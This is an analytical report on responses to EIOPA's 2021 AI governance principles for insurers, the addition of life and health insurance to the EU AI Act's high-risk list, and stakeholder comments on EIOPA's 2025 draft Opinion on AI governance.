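# Responses to EIOPA's 2021 AI governance principles and their influence on EU insurance rules

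## The 2021 report and its first reception

The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) is an EU body that coordinates national insurance supervisors. On 17 June 2021 it published *Artificial Intelligence Governance Principles*, a report by a group of outside experts on how insurers should govern their use of artificial intelligence. The report contains six principles and detailed advice on applying them. Three years later the EU adopted the AI Act, its law on AI across all sectors, which lists certain uses in life and health insurance as high-risk. In August 2025 EIOPA issued a formal Opinion to national supervisors on AI governance in insurance. It is hard to establish how much the 2021 report influenced these later rules, partly because the report and the AI Act draw on the same earlier guidelines.

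Insurers have always used statistics, and they commonly set prices with generalised linear models (GLMs), a standard type of statistical model that is fairly easy to explain. Newer techniques let them assess photographs of damaged cars, score claims for likely fraud, or set premiums from sensors that record how a customer drives. In a review of motor and health insurance, EIOPA found that 31% of participating insurers were already using AI in 2018 and another 24% were at the proof-of-concept stage. The expert group's conclusion rounds these figures to about a third and "another third", although 24% is closer to a quarter.

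### Who wrote it, and with what authority

EIOPA set up its Consultative Expert Group on Digital Ethics in insurance in September 2019 to follow up that review. The group was originally meant to develop principles for digital responsibility in general, but its work later narrowed to AI, in line with the European Commission's work. Annex 5 of the EIOPA report lists 40 members. Thirteen listed an insurer or pension company as their affiliation, including AXA, Zurich, Aviva and Achmea. Seven came from universities. Five came from bodies representing consumers, savers or financially excluded people: BEUC (the European consumer organisation), the German consumer federation vzbv, a Slovak consumer association, Financial Inclusion Europe, and BETTER FINANCE, which represents users of financial services. The rest included actuaries, consultants, a broker and a trade unionist.

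Two of the three chairs, Esko Kivisaari and Lutz Wilhelmy, came from the Actuarial Association of Europe, and the third, Pedro Écija Serrano, came from the accounting firm Grant Thornton. The list includes no national supervisors. It includes a national association, Insurance & Pension Denmark, but not the industry's federation, Insurance Europe.

According to the notice at the front of the report, the members support the overall framework but "do not necessarily agree with every single statement", and their views are not necessarily EIOPA's. Readers therefore cannot assume that BEUC, AXA or EIOPA endorsed any particular sentence. In its announcement, EIOPA (2021) described the guidance as "non-binding and illustrative", so an insurer that ignored it in 2021 broke no rule. The advice could gain force only if someone with formal powers took it up. EIOPA also called the findings a "highly valuable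 starting point" and promised to use them to identify possible supervisory initiatives.

### Six principles on existing foundations

Some of the advice, however, restates law that already bound insurers. Solvency II, the EU directive on insurers' capital, governance and risk management, requires them to have an effective system of governance, proportionate to the nature, scale and complexity of their business. They must also assess their own risks regularly, and they remain responsible for work they outsource. The Insurance Distribution Directive (IDD) covers how firms design and sell insurance products. It requires distributors to act honestly, fairly and professionally in their customers' best interests, give them comprehensible information, and check that a product still suits the customers it was designed for. The expert group thought these laws needed "unpacking" before firms could see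 what they meant for AI.

The insurance experts based their principles on the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, which set out seven requirements. The Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, a separate body covering every sector, had published these guidelines in April 2019. The insurance experts included a comparison of the two lists. They added proportionality, spread accountability over several principles, and left out environmental questions because their scope was already large.

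| Principle in the 2021 report | What firms should do | Nearest requirement in the 2019 Ethics Guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Proportionality | Assess the impact of each use of AI and match the safeguards to it | None |
| Fairness and non-discrimination | Balance the interests of everyone affected, monitor outcomes, reduce bias | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal well-being |
| Transparency and explainability | Prefer explainable models, above all for high-impact uses; fit explanations to their audience | Transparency; part of accountability |
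| Human oversight | Assign and document roles; train staff | Human agency and oversight |
| Data governance and record-keeping | Use accurate, complete and appropriate data; keep records that allow an audit | Privacy and data governance; part of accountability |
| Robustness and performance | Test and monitor systems; protect them against failure and attack | Technical robustness and safety |

### The practical tools

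To apply proportionality, an insurer carries out a use-case assessment, grading both the severity and the likelihood of the harm that a particular use of AI could cause as low, medium or high. A three-by-three grid in the EIOPA report combines the two grades into one. Severe but unlikely harm is graded medium, as is minor but likely harm, while severe harm of medium likelihood is graded high. The insurer then chooses safeguards to match the combined grade and checks whether together they are sufficient.

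The report uses ten indicators to assess severity. Six concern customers, including how many people the system affects, whether they are vulnerable and how essential the type of insurance is (motor and health cover rank high, mobile phone cover ranks low). Four concern the firm's continuity, finances, legal position and reputation. The report uses another seven indicators to assess likelihood, such as automated decisions, complex models and outsourced data. The experts based all this largely on assessments that insurers already made under data protection law and Solvency II.

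The insurer sets the weights and may decide that a single indicator justifies the top grade, so two firms could follow the method and grade the same system differently. Annex 2 defines the grades but leaves the medium grade for model complexity blank. The group was firmer on pricing and underwriting (deciding whether to accept a risk, and on what terms), and classed both as high-impact.

For high-impact uses, the group also listed eleven kinds of record in a table. A firm should record why it uses AI for the task, who built the system, how it collected and prepared the data, why it chose one type of algorithm over others, how it measures performance, and how its safeguards address the risks in the use-case assessment. Under the strictest entry, on code and data, the firm should keep the training data, the model's settings and the seeds of the random-number generator so that someone else could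 rebuild the model. If this is too burdensome, the firm may use other measures, provided that they keep the model auditable and the firm accountable. EIOPA reused tables from the report in its 2025 Opinion.

#### Fairness metrics

Deleting a protected attribute such as ethnicity from the data does not guarantee a fair result, because a complex model can reconstruct it from other variables. The group therefore described five fairness metrics, which are numerical tests of whether a system treats groups or similar individuals alike:

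- Demographic parity: each group receives the favourable decision at the same rate.
- Equalised odds: the system is right equally often for each group, both among people who merit the favourable decision and among those who do not.
- Equalised opportunities: a looser version of equalised odds, which looks only at errors over the favourable decision.
- Calibration: a given score means the same thing in every group.
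- Individual fairness: similar people receive similar treatment, whatever their group. The group's example is the same premium for the same risk.

These tests can conflict. If one group of drivers makes costlier claims on average than another, charging the same premium for the same risk gives the first group a higher average premium. Equalising the averages means charging different premiums for the same risk. The experts accepted that no metric suits every case and left the choice to the firm. They also judged the techniques for building such tests into AI systems "not mature enough to be directly recommended", and thought it premature to use them in regulation.

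Another obstacle was that insurers generally do not collect data on ethnicity, which they need to test their results by ethnic group. Some firms instead compared their results with census figures for postal districts. The group found this interesting for observation but advised against using it as a rule, since vulnerable people living in well-off districts could be disadvantaged.

#### Pricing by "willingness to pay"

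The members disagreed openly about pricing. Some insurers start from the cost of the risk, then adjust the premium for how likely a customer is to shop around or how high a price the customer will tolerate. In its short statement of the fairness principle, the EIOPA group told firms to avoid certain such practices, including those that aim to maximise a consumer's "willingness to pay". The chapter on fairness gives narrower advice, which applies when such practices unfairly harm consumers, particularly vulnerable ones, and in essential types of insurance.

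For essential insurance, the group's proposed compromise would bar insurers from maximising prices by modelling how sensitive a customer is to price or by checking live what a rival would charge that person. Insurers could still predict which customers might leave and offer them discounts, but could not use the prediction to charge loyal customers more. Under the compromise, renewal premiums should rise only with risk or cost.

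By then several American states had restricted pricing of this kind, and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority had proposed that renewing customers pay no more than equivalent new ones. Some members rejected these interventions, arguing that the freedom to conduct a business includes the freedom to give discounts, and that keeping customers is cheaper than finding new ones. Members also split over credit scores. Some would allow scores based on hard facts, such as insolvency, to affect prices in certain lines of insurance. Others would let insurers use them only against the risk of non-payment, for example by asking for the premium in advance. The report does not identify who took which side. The restriction the group worked out in the chapter is narrower than the short statement of the principle suggests.

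#### Explanations owed to customers

The experts recommended different explanations for different audiences. Supervisors and auditors should be able to see the data, the code and the reasons for technical choices, even where these include trade secrets. Insurers should tell customers why they were refused, or which main rating factors influence their premium, so that customers can check the data, challenge a mistake or change their behaviour. The group called these explanations "counterfactual", although the term usually means more than a list of factors. A counterfactual explanation would tell a driver, for instance, what the premium would have been with fewer speeding incidents.

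Customers may receive less detail about how a firm detects fraud, because a full account would help fraudsters. Where a firm has no practical alternative to an opaque model, as in image recognition, it may make up for the lack of explanation with closer human oversight and better data management. For high-impact uses in general, though, the group wanted models that firms could explain sufficiently, even if those models performed somewhat worse.

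### The first responses

On the day of publication, BETTER FINANCE (2021) welcomed the experts' findings and considered the report "an important stepping stone" towards better industry practice and future regulation. It had contributed to the work, so its lack of criticism is unsurprising. BEUC, vzbv and the Slovak association each had a member on the group, which amounts to a limited endorsement of the overall framework. Readers cannot tell from the report which passages these organisations disputed, because the group did not attribute its disagreements.

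A web search found no statement on the 2021 report by the industry body Insurance Europe. Its later comments were on the AI Act and EIOPA's draft Opinion, so they cannot be taken as its response to the report. The defence of discounts in the report reads like an insurer's argument, but the members who made it are anonymous.

Howell and Relwani (2021), in *Artificial intelligence governance principles*, a briefing for the actuarial consultancy Milliman, found "valuable guidance" in the report and suggested that British insurers could also compare their practice with it. They cautioned that it stays at the level of principle, so firms would have to look elsewhere for detailed techniques such as surrogate models, which make a complex model easier to interpret. The group's chairs had conceded in the foreword that some readers might want more specific guidance on particular forms of insurance,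 and they suggested that consumer associations, insurers and supervisors work on it together in their own markets. The criticism is justified for the fairness metrics, which the report lists with little help in choosing between them, but less so for record-keeping, where the list of what to keep is fairly concrete.

Lawyers were more interested in the report's legal force. Dambly and Beelen (2021), in *Analysis of the “Artificial Intelligence governance principles”*, called the experts' analysis "very rich" and asked whether insurers had to follow the recommendations or justify any departure from them. They concluded that the group's views were "purely advisory" until EIOPA's governing bodies decided otherwise. This is right, but it contradicts their opening description of the report as the first EU regulation of AI in insurance. They had no doubt that EIOPA would soon approve the document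 more formally and urged insurers to start applying it. The Opinion came nearly four years later, as a new document addressed to supervisors. Their summary also omits the advice on willingness to pay, which divided the group's members most.

The law firm CMS took a similar view on its news service, CMS Law-Now. It noted that the principles were not binding but treated them as a sign of where insurance market rules were heading. Mondaq's *Artificial intelligence governance principles*, a short notice about the report and Écija Serrano's part in it, pointed out that the Commission's draft AI law had no specific provisions for insurance. That was correct in 2021, before EIOPA wrote to the legislators about insurance in 2022.

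*Creating ethics guidelines for artificial intelligence and big data analytics customers* (Mullins, Holland and Cunneen, 2021) describes the group's sub-groups, which worked on distinct areas of insurance, and a long-running argument over precaution. Some members feared that regulation would damage innovation, and pointed to benefits such as safer driving and cover for people who had been hard to insure. Others worried about vulnerable customers and financial exclusion. Mullins and Holland were academic members of the group writing about their own work, so the article is poor evidence of how outsiders received that work, but it helps explain why so much of the advice is qualified.

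National supervisors had no seats on the group, and none of these commentators reports their reaction to the report. The dated responses all appeared within five months of publication and are closer to predictions of how the report would be used than to assessments of it.

### Three kinds of evidence of influence

Praise in 2021 is weak evidence that the report changed any later rule. Copied text is much better evidence, because a later document that repeats a table's wording entry by entry is unlikely to do so by coincidence. The direction of copying still needs checking, though. The report and the article by Mullins and colleagues, for example, share whole sentences, including the remark that concerns about human autonomy "cannot be simply dismissed as dystopian fantasies". Two of the article's authors sat on the group, so either text could have been the source.

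An explicit citation shows that the later writers knew the report and were willing to acknowledge it, but they might have written the same rule without it.

The weakest evidence of the report's influence is the resemblance between its six principles and the AI Act. Both cover human oversight, data governance and record-keeping. The Commission published its proposal for the Act in April 2021, two months before the report came out, and based it on the same 2019 Ethics Guidelines that the expert group used. The two texts would therefore be similar even if neither had influenced the other.

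## How life and health insurance entered the AI Act's high-risk list

The AI Act places its most demanding requirements on high-risk AI systems, and Annex III lists the stand-alone uses that count as high-risk. When the European Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021, the list included systems that assess people's creditworthiness but nothing specific to insurance. The 2021 report had not yet been published and did not influence this list. Insurance entered the list later, while national governments were negotiating their position in the Council of the EU.

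### The first entry

A working party of national officials prepared the Council's position, working from a series of compromise texts drafted by the country holding the six-month Presidency. Slovenia, which then held it, circulated the first, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), on 29 November 2021. This text added a point 5(d) on systems for "insurance premium setting, underwritings and claims assessments", without limiting the type of insurance. In recital 37, one of the numbered introductory paragraphs that explain an EU law, the Presidency argued that poorly designed or used systems could have serious consequences for people's lives, "including financial exclusion and discrimination".

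Eighteen governments had sent written comments the month before. The Presidency did not say which of them, if any, had asked for insurance to be added to the list, and its summary of the changes mentions neither EIOPA nor the 2021 report.

The entry's breadth alarmed some in the industry. The software company msg warned in *Artificial Intelligence* that the entry would subject many insurance applications to extensive regulation. Because the Commission's definition of AI also included statistical approaches, the entry might even cover established ways of calculating premiums that insurers did not regard as AI.

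### EIOPA's letter of July 2022

On 4 July 2022 Petra Hielkema, EIOPA's chair, wrote to the European commissioner Thierry Breton, the two members leading Parliament's work on the Act, and the finance minister of Czechia, which had just taken over the Presidency. In *EIOPA letter to co-legislators on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (Hielkema, 2022), she supported the Act's aims but asked for insurance uses to stay off the high-risk list "at this stage". EIOPA wanted a comprehensive legislative impact assessment first, to consider whether any insurance use belonged on the list.

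EIOPA objected mainly that the Act would duplicate existing rules, because its requirement for a quality management system would overlap with the governance rules in Solvency II. EIOPA also thought that a law for all sectors would fit insurance poorly. Actuaries already oversee some pricing and underwriting systems, and insurers are allowed to set prices using data, such as age or disability, that firms in some other sectors are not. EIOPA therefore proposed issuing its own guidelines to build AI governance into Solvency II and the IDD.

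In the debate over the Act, Hielkema cited the 2021 report twice in support of the case against listing. The first citation was to show that EIOPA was already dealing with AI, on principles "aligned with" those of the Act, and the second was as an example of guidance written for insurers, including on particular uses.

Hielkema partly conceded the argument's weak point. AI was not in wide use when the EU adopted Solvency II and the IDD, so neither law addressed its specific features. The 2021 report did, but it was not binding on insurers.

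In an annex to the letter, EIOPA made narrower requests. It wanted any specific requirements to cover only the types of insurance that matter for fundamental rights, and to focus on individuals rather than corporate clients. It asked for a narrow definition of claims management, including fraud detection, and for small insurers to get the same treatment as small banks. It also wanted the Act to refer to insurance law as it already did to banking law. Finally, it asked for the EU's financial authorities to have a permanent observer's seat on the new AI board.

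The annex also objected that the definition of AI was broad enough to include GLMs. EIOPA wanted a definition limited to systems that learn from data without a human programming them for the task. Later that year, the Council narrowed the definition to machine learning and systems that reason from encoded knowledge, but it remained unclear whether this excluded GLMs. In the third compromise text, of September 2022, the Council of the EU (2022) named logistic regression, which is a GLM, as an example of machine learning.

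### Removal and return

The insurance entry was gone from the second compromise text when national officials discussed it on 20 July 2022, sixteen days after the letter. The timing suggests that EIOPA may have influenced the change, but governments also had their own doubts. Agence Europe reported in *Artificial intelligence, Czech Presidency of EU Council wants to review European Commission's powers* that a number of them feared overly broad terms would classify harmless systems as high-risk.

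In its comments on the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text for Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), Italy wrote that it "strongly opposes" removing insurance from the high-risk list. It argued that the removal could weaken consumer protection and leave banks and insurers under different rules in the same financial market. Italy proposed an entry covering the whole insurance sector, with the Commission and EIOPA working out the specific uses later. It cited EIOPA's letter in support. In that letter, Hielkema had asked for supervisors to have a stronger role in identifying high-risk uses, but also for insurance to stay off the list in the meantime.

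On 19 October the Czech Presidency decided to "reinsert some specific use cases" in its fourth compromise text. The text listed risk assessment and pricing for "insurance products that include life and health insurance", but did not restore claims assessment (Council of the EU, 2022). It exempted systems that micro and small firms provide for their own use, copying the existing exception for credit scoring.

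The word "include" left it unclear whether the entry also covered other types of insurance. PYMNTS (2022) described insurance as "a heated topic" in the Council, and the Presidency changed the wording again before ministers voted. The version they adopted on 6 December restricted the entry to risk assessment and pricing "in relation to natural persons" in life and health insurance (Council of the EU, 2022). This excluded corporate clients and made clear that motor and home insurance were not on the list.

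### Parliament's version and the final text

The European Parliament (2023) adopted its own position in June 2023, based on a committee report. It also chose life and health insurance, but covered systems that make or materially influence decisions on whether a person is eligible for cover. This would have applied to automated refusals. The text was less clear about systems that accept everyone but charge some people a price they cannot pay.

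While the institutions negotiated the final text, the industry federation Insurance Europe still wanted insurance removed from the high-risk list. Its *Key messages in view of the ongoing trilogue discussions* asked for a narrow entry if life and health insurance had to be included. The negotiators adopted the Council's wording almost unchanged as Annex III, point 5(c), but left out the exception for small firms. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

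| Version | Insurance uses on the high-risk list | Claims handling | Exception for small firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | None | No | Not applicable |
| First Council compromise, November 2021 | Premium setting, underwriting and claims assessment in all insurance | Yes | No |
| Second Council compromise, July 2022 | None | No | Not applicable |
| Fourth Council compromise, October 2022 | Risk assessment and pricing for products that "include" life and health insurance | No | Yes |
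| Council position, December 2022 | Risk assessment and pricing of individuals in life and health insurance | No | Yes |
| Parliament position, June 2023 | Decisions on individuals' eligibility for life and health insurance | No | No |
| Final Act, 2024 | Risk assessment and pricing of individuals in life and health insurance | No | No |

Dropping claims handling from the high-risk list matters to customers because point 5(c) covers a system that sets the premium for a private health policy, but not one that later rejects a claim under the same policy.

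### The arguments over listing

On the day of the Council's vote, Insurance Europe protested in *Insurers criticise inclusion of sector in AI Act high-risk list* (2022). William Vidonja, its head of conduct and business, complained that insurance was the only sector, apart from a limited use in digital infrastructure, that the Council had added without a proper analysis or legislative impact assessment. The Council's own summary confirms that the two additions were critical digital infrastructure and life and health insurance.

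Vidonja also argued that insurers already faced strict supervision and that duplicate rules would hinder innovation "without bringing any benefits to consumers". But if nobody had assessed the effects of listing, as the complaint about procedure held, insurers could not know that it would bring no benefits.

EIOPA kept its position after the vote. In *Acting on AI*, an article in Insurance Europe's 2022–2023 annual report, Hielkema repeated that insurance uses should not count as high-risk "at this stage". Hielkema pointed out that rules made under Solvency II already covered data quality, model validation and record-keeping in detail, and asked for an explicit exclusion for the models insurers use to calculate their capital requirements. The case for excluding these models was strong because they use non-personal data and pose no risk of discrimination.

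Recital 58 of the final Act justifies the listing by stating that AI systems used for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance can significantly affect people's livelihoods and, if badly designed, can infringe their fundamental rights. It repeats the Slovenian Presidency's warning about financial exclusion and discrimination almost word for word. It also states that systems provided for by EU law to calculate insurers' capital requirements are not high-risk, as Hielkema had asked.

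The two sides disagreed mainly about whether existing insurance law protects individuals well enough. An insurer could comply with both Solvency II and the IDD while using a model that disadvantages an ethnic minority without anyone noticing. Equality and data protection law would apply, but neither requires the technical documentation and testing that the AI Act does. A legislative impact assessment could have measured this gap.

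### What the listing requires

The Act assigns some duties to the provider, which develops a system or places it on the market, and others to the deployer, which uses it. An insurer that builds its own model to price life insurance is both provider and deployer.

A provider must manage the system's risks throughout its life and use training data that are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must write technical documentation, make the system log events automatically, give deployers clear instructions, and design the system so that people can oversee it. The system must also be suitably accurate, robust and secure. For insurance, the provider checks compliance without an outside body, then signs a declaration of conformity and registers the system in an EU database. After launch, it must monitor the system and report serious incidents.

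A deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. It must tell customers when it uses a high-risk AI system to make or help make decisions about them. Customers significantly affected by such a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it.

Before first using a listed system, an insurer must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. The assessment describes how and how often the insurer will use the system, which groups of people it is likely to affect and what harm they might suffer. It also states who will oversee the system and what the insurer will do if things go wrong, including how customers can complain. The insurer then reports the results to the supervisor. This resembles the use-case assessment in the 2021 report, but the expert group's method also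 included scores for harm to the firm's own finances and reputation.

The AI Act gives some relief to firms under financial services law. An insurer that complies with that law's internal governance rules also meets most of the Act's requirements for a quality management system, except those on risk management, monitoring after launch and incident reporting. A similar rule covers the deployer's duty to monitor, and insurers can keep logs and documentation with their existing records. The relief does not cover data quality, human oversight or the fundamental rights impact assessment. Financial supervisors will normally enforce the Act for insurers, although a member state may choose another authority.

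Some systems on the list are exempt from high-risk status. In the final negotiations, the Council of the EU described a compromise under which systems in Annex III are high-risk unless the provider judges that they pose no significant risk of harm. The final Act allows this exemption for narrow tasks, such as preparing material for a human decision, but never for systems that profile individuals. A tool that only sorts incoming documents might therefore be exempt, but a model that predicts an applicant's state of health would not be.

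### Whether the 2021 report shaped the listing

There is little evidence that the report led to the insurance entry. The final wording comes from the Council's text of late 2022, and the reasons in recital 58 go back to November 2021. The Act also departs from the experts' advice by leaving out motor insurance, which they ranked alongside health insurance as essential. No published document shows that a government read the report in the autumn of 2021 and proposed an insurance entry as a result, though this is possible.

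There is a stronger case that EIOPA's letter had influence, although on the details of the entry rather than on whether to list insurance. The final entry covers only life and health insurance for individuals, it omits claims handling, and the relief for banks now extends to insurers. All of this is close to what EIOPA requested in its annex. But insurers also wanted a narrow entry, and the Council did not credit EIOPA in its summaries of the changes. Italy, the only government known to have cited the letter, used it to argue for putting insurance back on the list.

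The similarity between the Act's requirements and the report's six principles is no better evidence of the report's influence, because both draw on the High-Level Expert Group's 2019 Ethics Guidelines. The legislators acknowledged this source in the fourth compromise text, which includes a recital on building on the group's work. Agence Europe reported that the Czech Presidency also used that work for its new test of which systems are high-risk. The final Act describes the 2019 guidelines in recital 27 and does not mention the insurance report.

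### The postponement to December 2027

The obligations for uses listed in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, with technical standards unfinished, the Commission proposed starting them once standards and guidance were ready. Negotiators agreed on an amended version on 6 May 2026, and the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) records that member states' ambassadors confirmed it a week later. The resulting law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, delayed the start by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use when the obligations start will generally fall under them only if their design changes significantly.

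Insurers had welcomed a delay but disliked the Commission's method. Insurance Europe's *Digital Omnibus* argued that firms would constantly risk having only six months' notice if the start date depended on a future Commission decision. The federation asked for a fixed date and a fast-track procedure, and it got the fixed date.

Insurance Europe also wanted legislators to remove the fundamental rights impact assessment, or at least merge it with the assessment that firms already make under data protection law. It objected that, among private firms, the duty falls on insurers and banks but not on most others that use high-risk AI systems, which is a reasonable complaint about consistency. Its argument that the new assessment duplicates the existing one is weaker, because the federation acknowledged that it covers more than personal data, and the Act already lets firms build on the data protection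 assessment.

The federation supported a further proposal to spare firms from registering systems that qualify for the exception for low-risk tasks. The Commission estimates that this would save up to €148,500 a year across the EU, or little more than €3 for each company that benefits.

Insurance Europe also listed provisions of insurance law that it thought overlapped with the Act, and asked the Commission to explain where complying with one would satisfy the other. Some of the provisions it paired overlap only loosely. For example, it matched Article 13 of the Act with Article 18 of the IDD, but Article 13 covers what a provider tells the firm using its system, while Article 18 covers what an insurer or broker tells customers.

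The Act gave the Commission until February 2026 to publish guidelines, with practical examples, on which systems are high-risk. The Commission opened a consultation on 6 June 2025, and *The Artificial Intelligence Act and Insurance Sector Overview* (Chambers and Partners) noted that it covered risk assessment in insurance. The Actuarial Association of Europe (2025), which had supplied two of the expert group's three chairs, responded to the consultation. Insurance Europe was still calling for prompt guidance when it commented on the postponement.

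## Responses to EIOPA's draft Opinion, February to May 2025

Existing insurance law continued to apply to uses of AI outside the Act's high-risk list, such as motor pricing and claims handling. EIOPA's *Consultation Paper on Opinion on Artificial Intelligence Governance and Risk Management* (2025), dated 10 February, explained how EIOPA thought that law applied to them. The consultation opened on 12 February (EIOPA, 2025) and ran until 12 May.

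The paper contained a draft Opinion, a formal text meant to get national supervisors to apply EU law consistently. It was addressed to supervisors and described what they should expect of insurers and brokers. A firm would first assess the risk of each AI use, then choose safeguards to match. These would cover fairness and ethics, data governance, record-keeping, explainability, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The draft excluded prohibited and high-risk AI systems.

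### What the draft took from the 2021 report

EIOPA wrote in a footnote that the draft "leverages on" the 2021 report. Annex I reproduced three parts of that report: the indicators for assessing impact, the table of eleven kinds of record, and the five fairness metrics. EIOPA credited the expert group under each. It presented them as the group's views and as practical illustrations, and left each insurer to develop the framework that suited its business.

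Parts of the main text also resemble the 2021 report, without credit. In one paragraph, EIOPA tells insurers to consider an AI system's effects on their business continuity, finances, legal obligations and reputation, which are the expert group's four indicators of harm to the firm. In another, it allows insurers to compensate with stronger data governance or human oversight when nobody can fully explain an image-processing system, as the group had advised. Coincidence is unlikely because EIOPA was plainly working with the report, but only the footnote and the annex document the borrowing.

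### Who responded

The fullest responses considered here came from the industry federation Insurance Europe, the financial users' federation BETTER FINANCE, and the Actuarial Association of Europe (AAE). The last two had been represented on the expert group. The internal auditors' body, ECIIA, also replied. Its *EIOPA Launches Consultation on AI Governance and Risk Management in Insurance* (2025) lists its main requests: a clearer distinction between internal and external audit, more emphasis on strong governance, and an explanation of how the guidance fitted with the AI Act.

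EIOPA also has a standing Insurance and Reinsurance Stakeholder Group (IRSG), whose members include insurers and consumer representatives. It is separate from the expert group, which the draft also calls a "stakeholder group". In its advice of 12 May, the IRSG (2025) reported so much "intense debate" among its members that the space allowed for answers was too small. That remark alone does not show that industry and consumer members were on opposite sides.

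### Whether the draft created new duties

EIOPA wrote that the draft "does not set out new requirements". Insurance Europe's *Response to EIOPA consultation paper on its Opinion on AI governance* (2025) questioned this, because the draft often stated what insurers "should" do and supervisors might treat such expectations as obligations. The federation asked EIOPA to delete anything that the cited laws did not explicitly cover, or label it as a suggestion. It also objected to the phrase "responsible use", which it could not find as a general requirement in Solvency II or the IDD.

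Respondents also objected that the record-keeping table from the 2021 report was headed "high-risk AI use cases", although the draft excluded high-risk AI systems. Insurance Europe attributed the term to paragraph 3.23, where EIOPA had written "higher risk", but the draft did contradict itself. Another paragraph described the fairness metrics as examples for "high-risk AI systems". In AAE's *EIOPA Consultation*, the actuaries also asked for these references to be removed. The expert group had designed the table for high-impact uses, so EIOPA could have fixed the problem by changing the label.

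BETTER FINANCE took the opposite view of record-keeping. In *BETTER FINANCE responds to EIOPA’s Public Consultation on the Opinion on AI*, Commain argued that insurers already had to keep orderly records of their business and product approvals, and that including AI in them was "merely the logical extension of existing legislation to new processes". The federation agreed with EIOPA that the Opinion should not go beyond existing legislation.

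Commain nevertheless wanted insurers to document every step in developing and deploying every AI system, because supervisors could not otherwise check a firm's claim that a system was low-risk. This is a good reason to keep some records of every system, but the draft asked only for records in proportion to the risk. Existing law clearly supports a general duty to keep records, but it is much less clear that insurers must keep the seeds of a random-number generator, one of the items in the 2021 table. EIOPA presented the table as an example, but as an example of records that "should be kept", and Insurance Europe reasonably asked it to change that wording.

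According to DLA Piper's *AI and insurance* (2025), a law firm's summary of EIOPA's feedback statement, other respondents wanted more detail, such as risk criteria or standard templates for documentation. Some preferred to wait for the measures implementing the AI Act, while others said that most AI systems were not high-risk and needed a common approach straight away.

In *Consultation on EIOPA's Opinion on AI governance and risk management* (2025), a summary of its response, the AAE argued that GLMs, which are long-established and explainable, should not carry the same governance burden as opaque AI systems. It stated there that GLMs are not AI under the Act, but in the full response it said only that they are "generally considered" to fall outside the definition. Settling the point would have changed less than the actuaries hoped because, as EIOPA noted in the draft, insurance law already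 requires adequate and proportionate governance of mathematical models, whether or not they count as AI.

### Bias and fairness metrics

In its section on fairness, EIOPA described the data for training and testing AI as "accurate, complete, representative and free of bias". It did not attribute this wording to the 2021 report. Insurance Europe called "free of bias" unrealistic, because a firm may discover a bias only after running the model and examining the results. It suggested testing for bias early and often, then correcting it where appropriate. If EIOPA would not delete the phrase, Insurance Europe wanted it limited to "unwanted bias", but did not explain who would decide which biases were unwanted.

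The AAE proposed that insurers show they had taken reasonable steps to find and reduce bias. It also pointed out an inconsistency, since EIOPA told firms in another paragraph to assess and correct biases in their data, which would be unnecessary if the data had none.

BETTER FINANCE agreed that unbiased data were often hard to obtain, but wanted conditions on the use of imperfect data. Commain would allow some leeway for minor internal tools and apply the requirements most strictly to underwriting, pricing and claims. An insurer using imperfect data would have to prove that it understood how the flaws affected the results, monitor the risk to customers, and provide human oversight and a means of redress. It should abandon the system beyond a certain limit, which the response does not define. Neither of the other two responses included a requirement to give up a system because of its data.

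The argument over metrics, by contrast, was about material from the 2021 report. Insurance Europe wanted EIOPA to remove the reference to the five metrics because it found nothing in them specific to insurance. Two of them, however, do have insurance examples, which are charging the same premium for the same risk (individual fairness) and advertising an insurance offer to men and women (equalised opportunities). The criticism fits the other three better, since their examples come from recruitment and medical diagnosis. The recruitment examples were also outside the draft's scope, because recruitment is on the AI Act's high-risk list. Better examples would have solved the problem, while removing the metrics would have given insurers less help with the monitoring that EIOPA expected.

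The AAE welcomed the annexes but warned that fairness metrics could mislead if firms applied them uncritically. It wanted insurers to use the metrics only where appropriate, alongside professional judgement. It also asked EIOPA to clarify which definition of fairness firms should apply, a choice the expert group had left to firms. A prescribed definition would make firms easier to compare but leave less room for the judgement the actuaries wanted to protect.

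The actuaries also said that insurers with no data on race or gender struggle to test for bias, a problem that had come up in 2021. They asked for guidance on indirect tests, which the expert group had been cautious about.

Commain did not comment on the metrics but did discuss pricing. EIOPA had referred on pricing to its 2023 statement on differential pricing instead of the 2021 report, because the expert group that wrote the report had disagreed about it. BETTER FINANCE welcomed the reference and added that unchecked use of AI to optimise prices should never lead to price discrimination.

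### What proportionality is measured against

All respondents supported proportionality, but the draft Opinion used more than one test for it. EIOPA cited the Solvency II test (the nature, scale and complexity of operations) and the IDD test (the nature of the product), then told firms to adapt their safeguards to each use of AI.

The AAE contrasted the Solvency II test with "EIOPA's earlier work on digital ethics", which it read as focusing on the risk of harm to individuals. It gave the example of a small insurer whose claims system could seriously affect policyholders' lives. Light controls might suit the firm's size but would not be enough given the possible harm.

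This comment concerns the central method of the 2021 report, but it slightly overstates the contrast, because the expert group also counted harm to the firm. The draft leaned towards the group's approach by allowing lighter safeguards for systems with little effect on customers or on the insurer's financial commitments. But EIOPA also applied the Solvency II phrase "nature, scale, and complexity" to the use of AI itself, even though a simple system used on a small scale can still wrongly refuse someone a large claim.

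The actuaries also wanted firms to consider customers' vulnerability and financial literacy. Vulnerability was already among the expert group's indicators, but EIOPA had not mentioned it in the main text. The actuaries also pointed out that AI in motor or home insurance could affect people's access to essential services.

The AAE suggested removing or clarifying the "severity" and "likelihood" headings in the 2021 indicators because it feared that firms would try to put numbers on risks they could better judge in words. But the expert group's grades were already in words, and its grid does not work without both headings, so only clarifying them would have kept the method intact.

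Insurance Europe found the proportionality test in the main text "vague and undefined". It wanted different expectations for customer-facing and internal systems, for providers and deployers, and for generative AI and older machine learning. It also warned that using possible discrimination as a criterion would make every system affecting customers high-risk, since any of them might discriminate. This overstates the problem, because the possible effect on non-discrimination was one criterion among several, and an insurer's own assessment cannot put a system on the AI Act's high-risk list.

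Commain was wary of assuming that internal systems were harmless, because a seemingly trivial tool could fail and disrupt services to customers. BETTER FINANCE therefore wanted firms to properly assess a system, and document the assessment, before treating it as low-risk.

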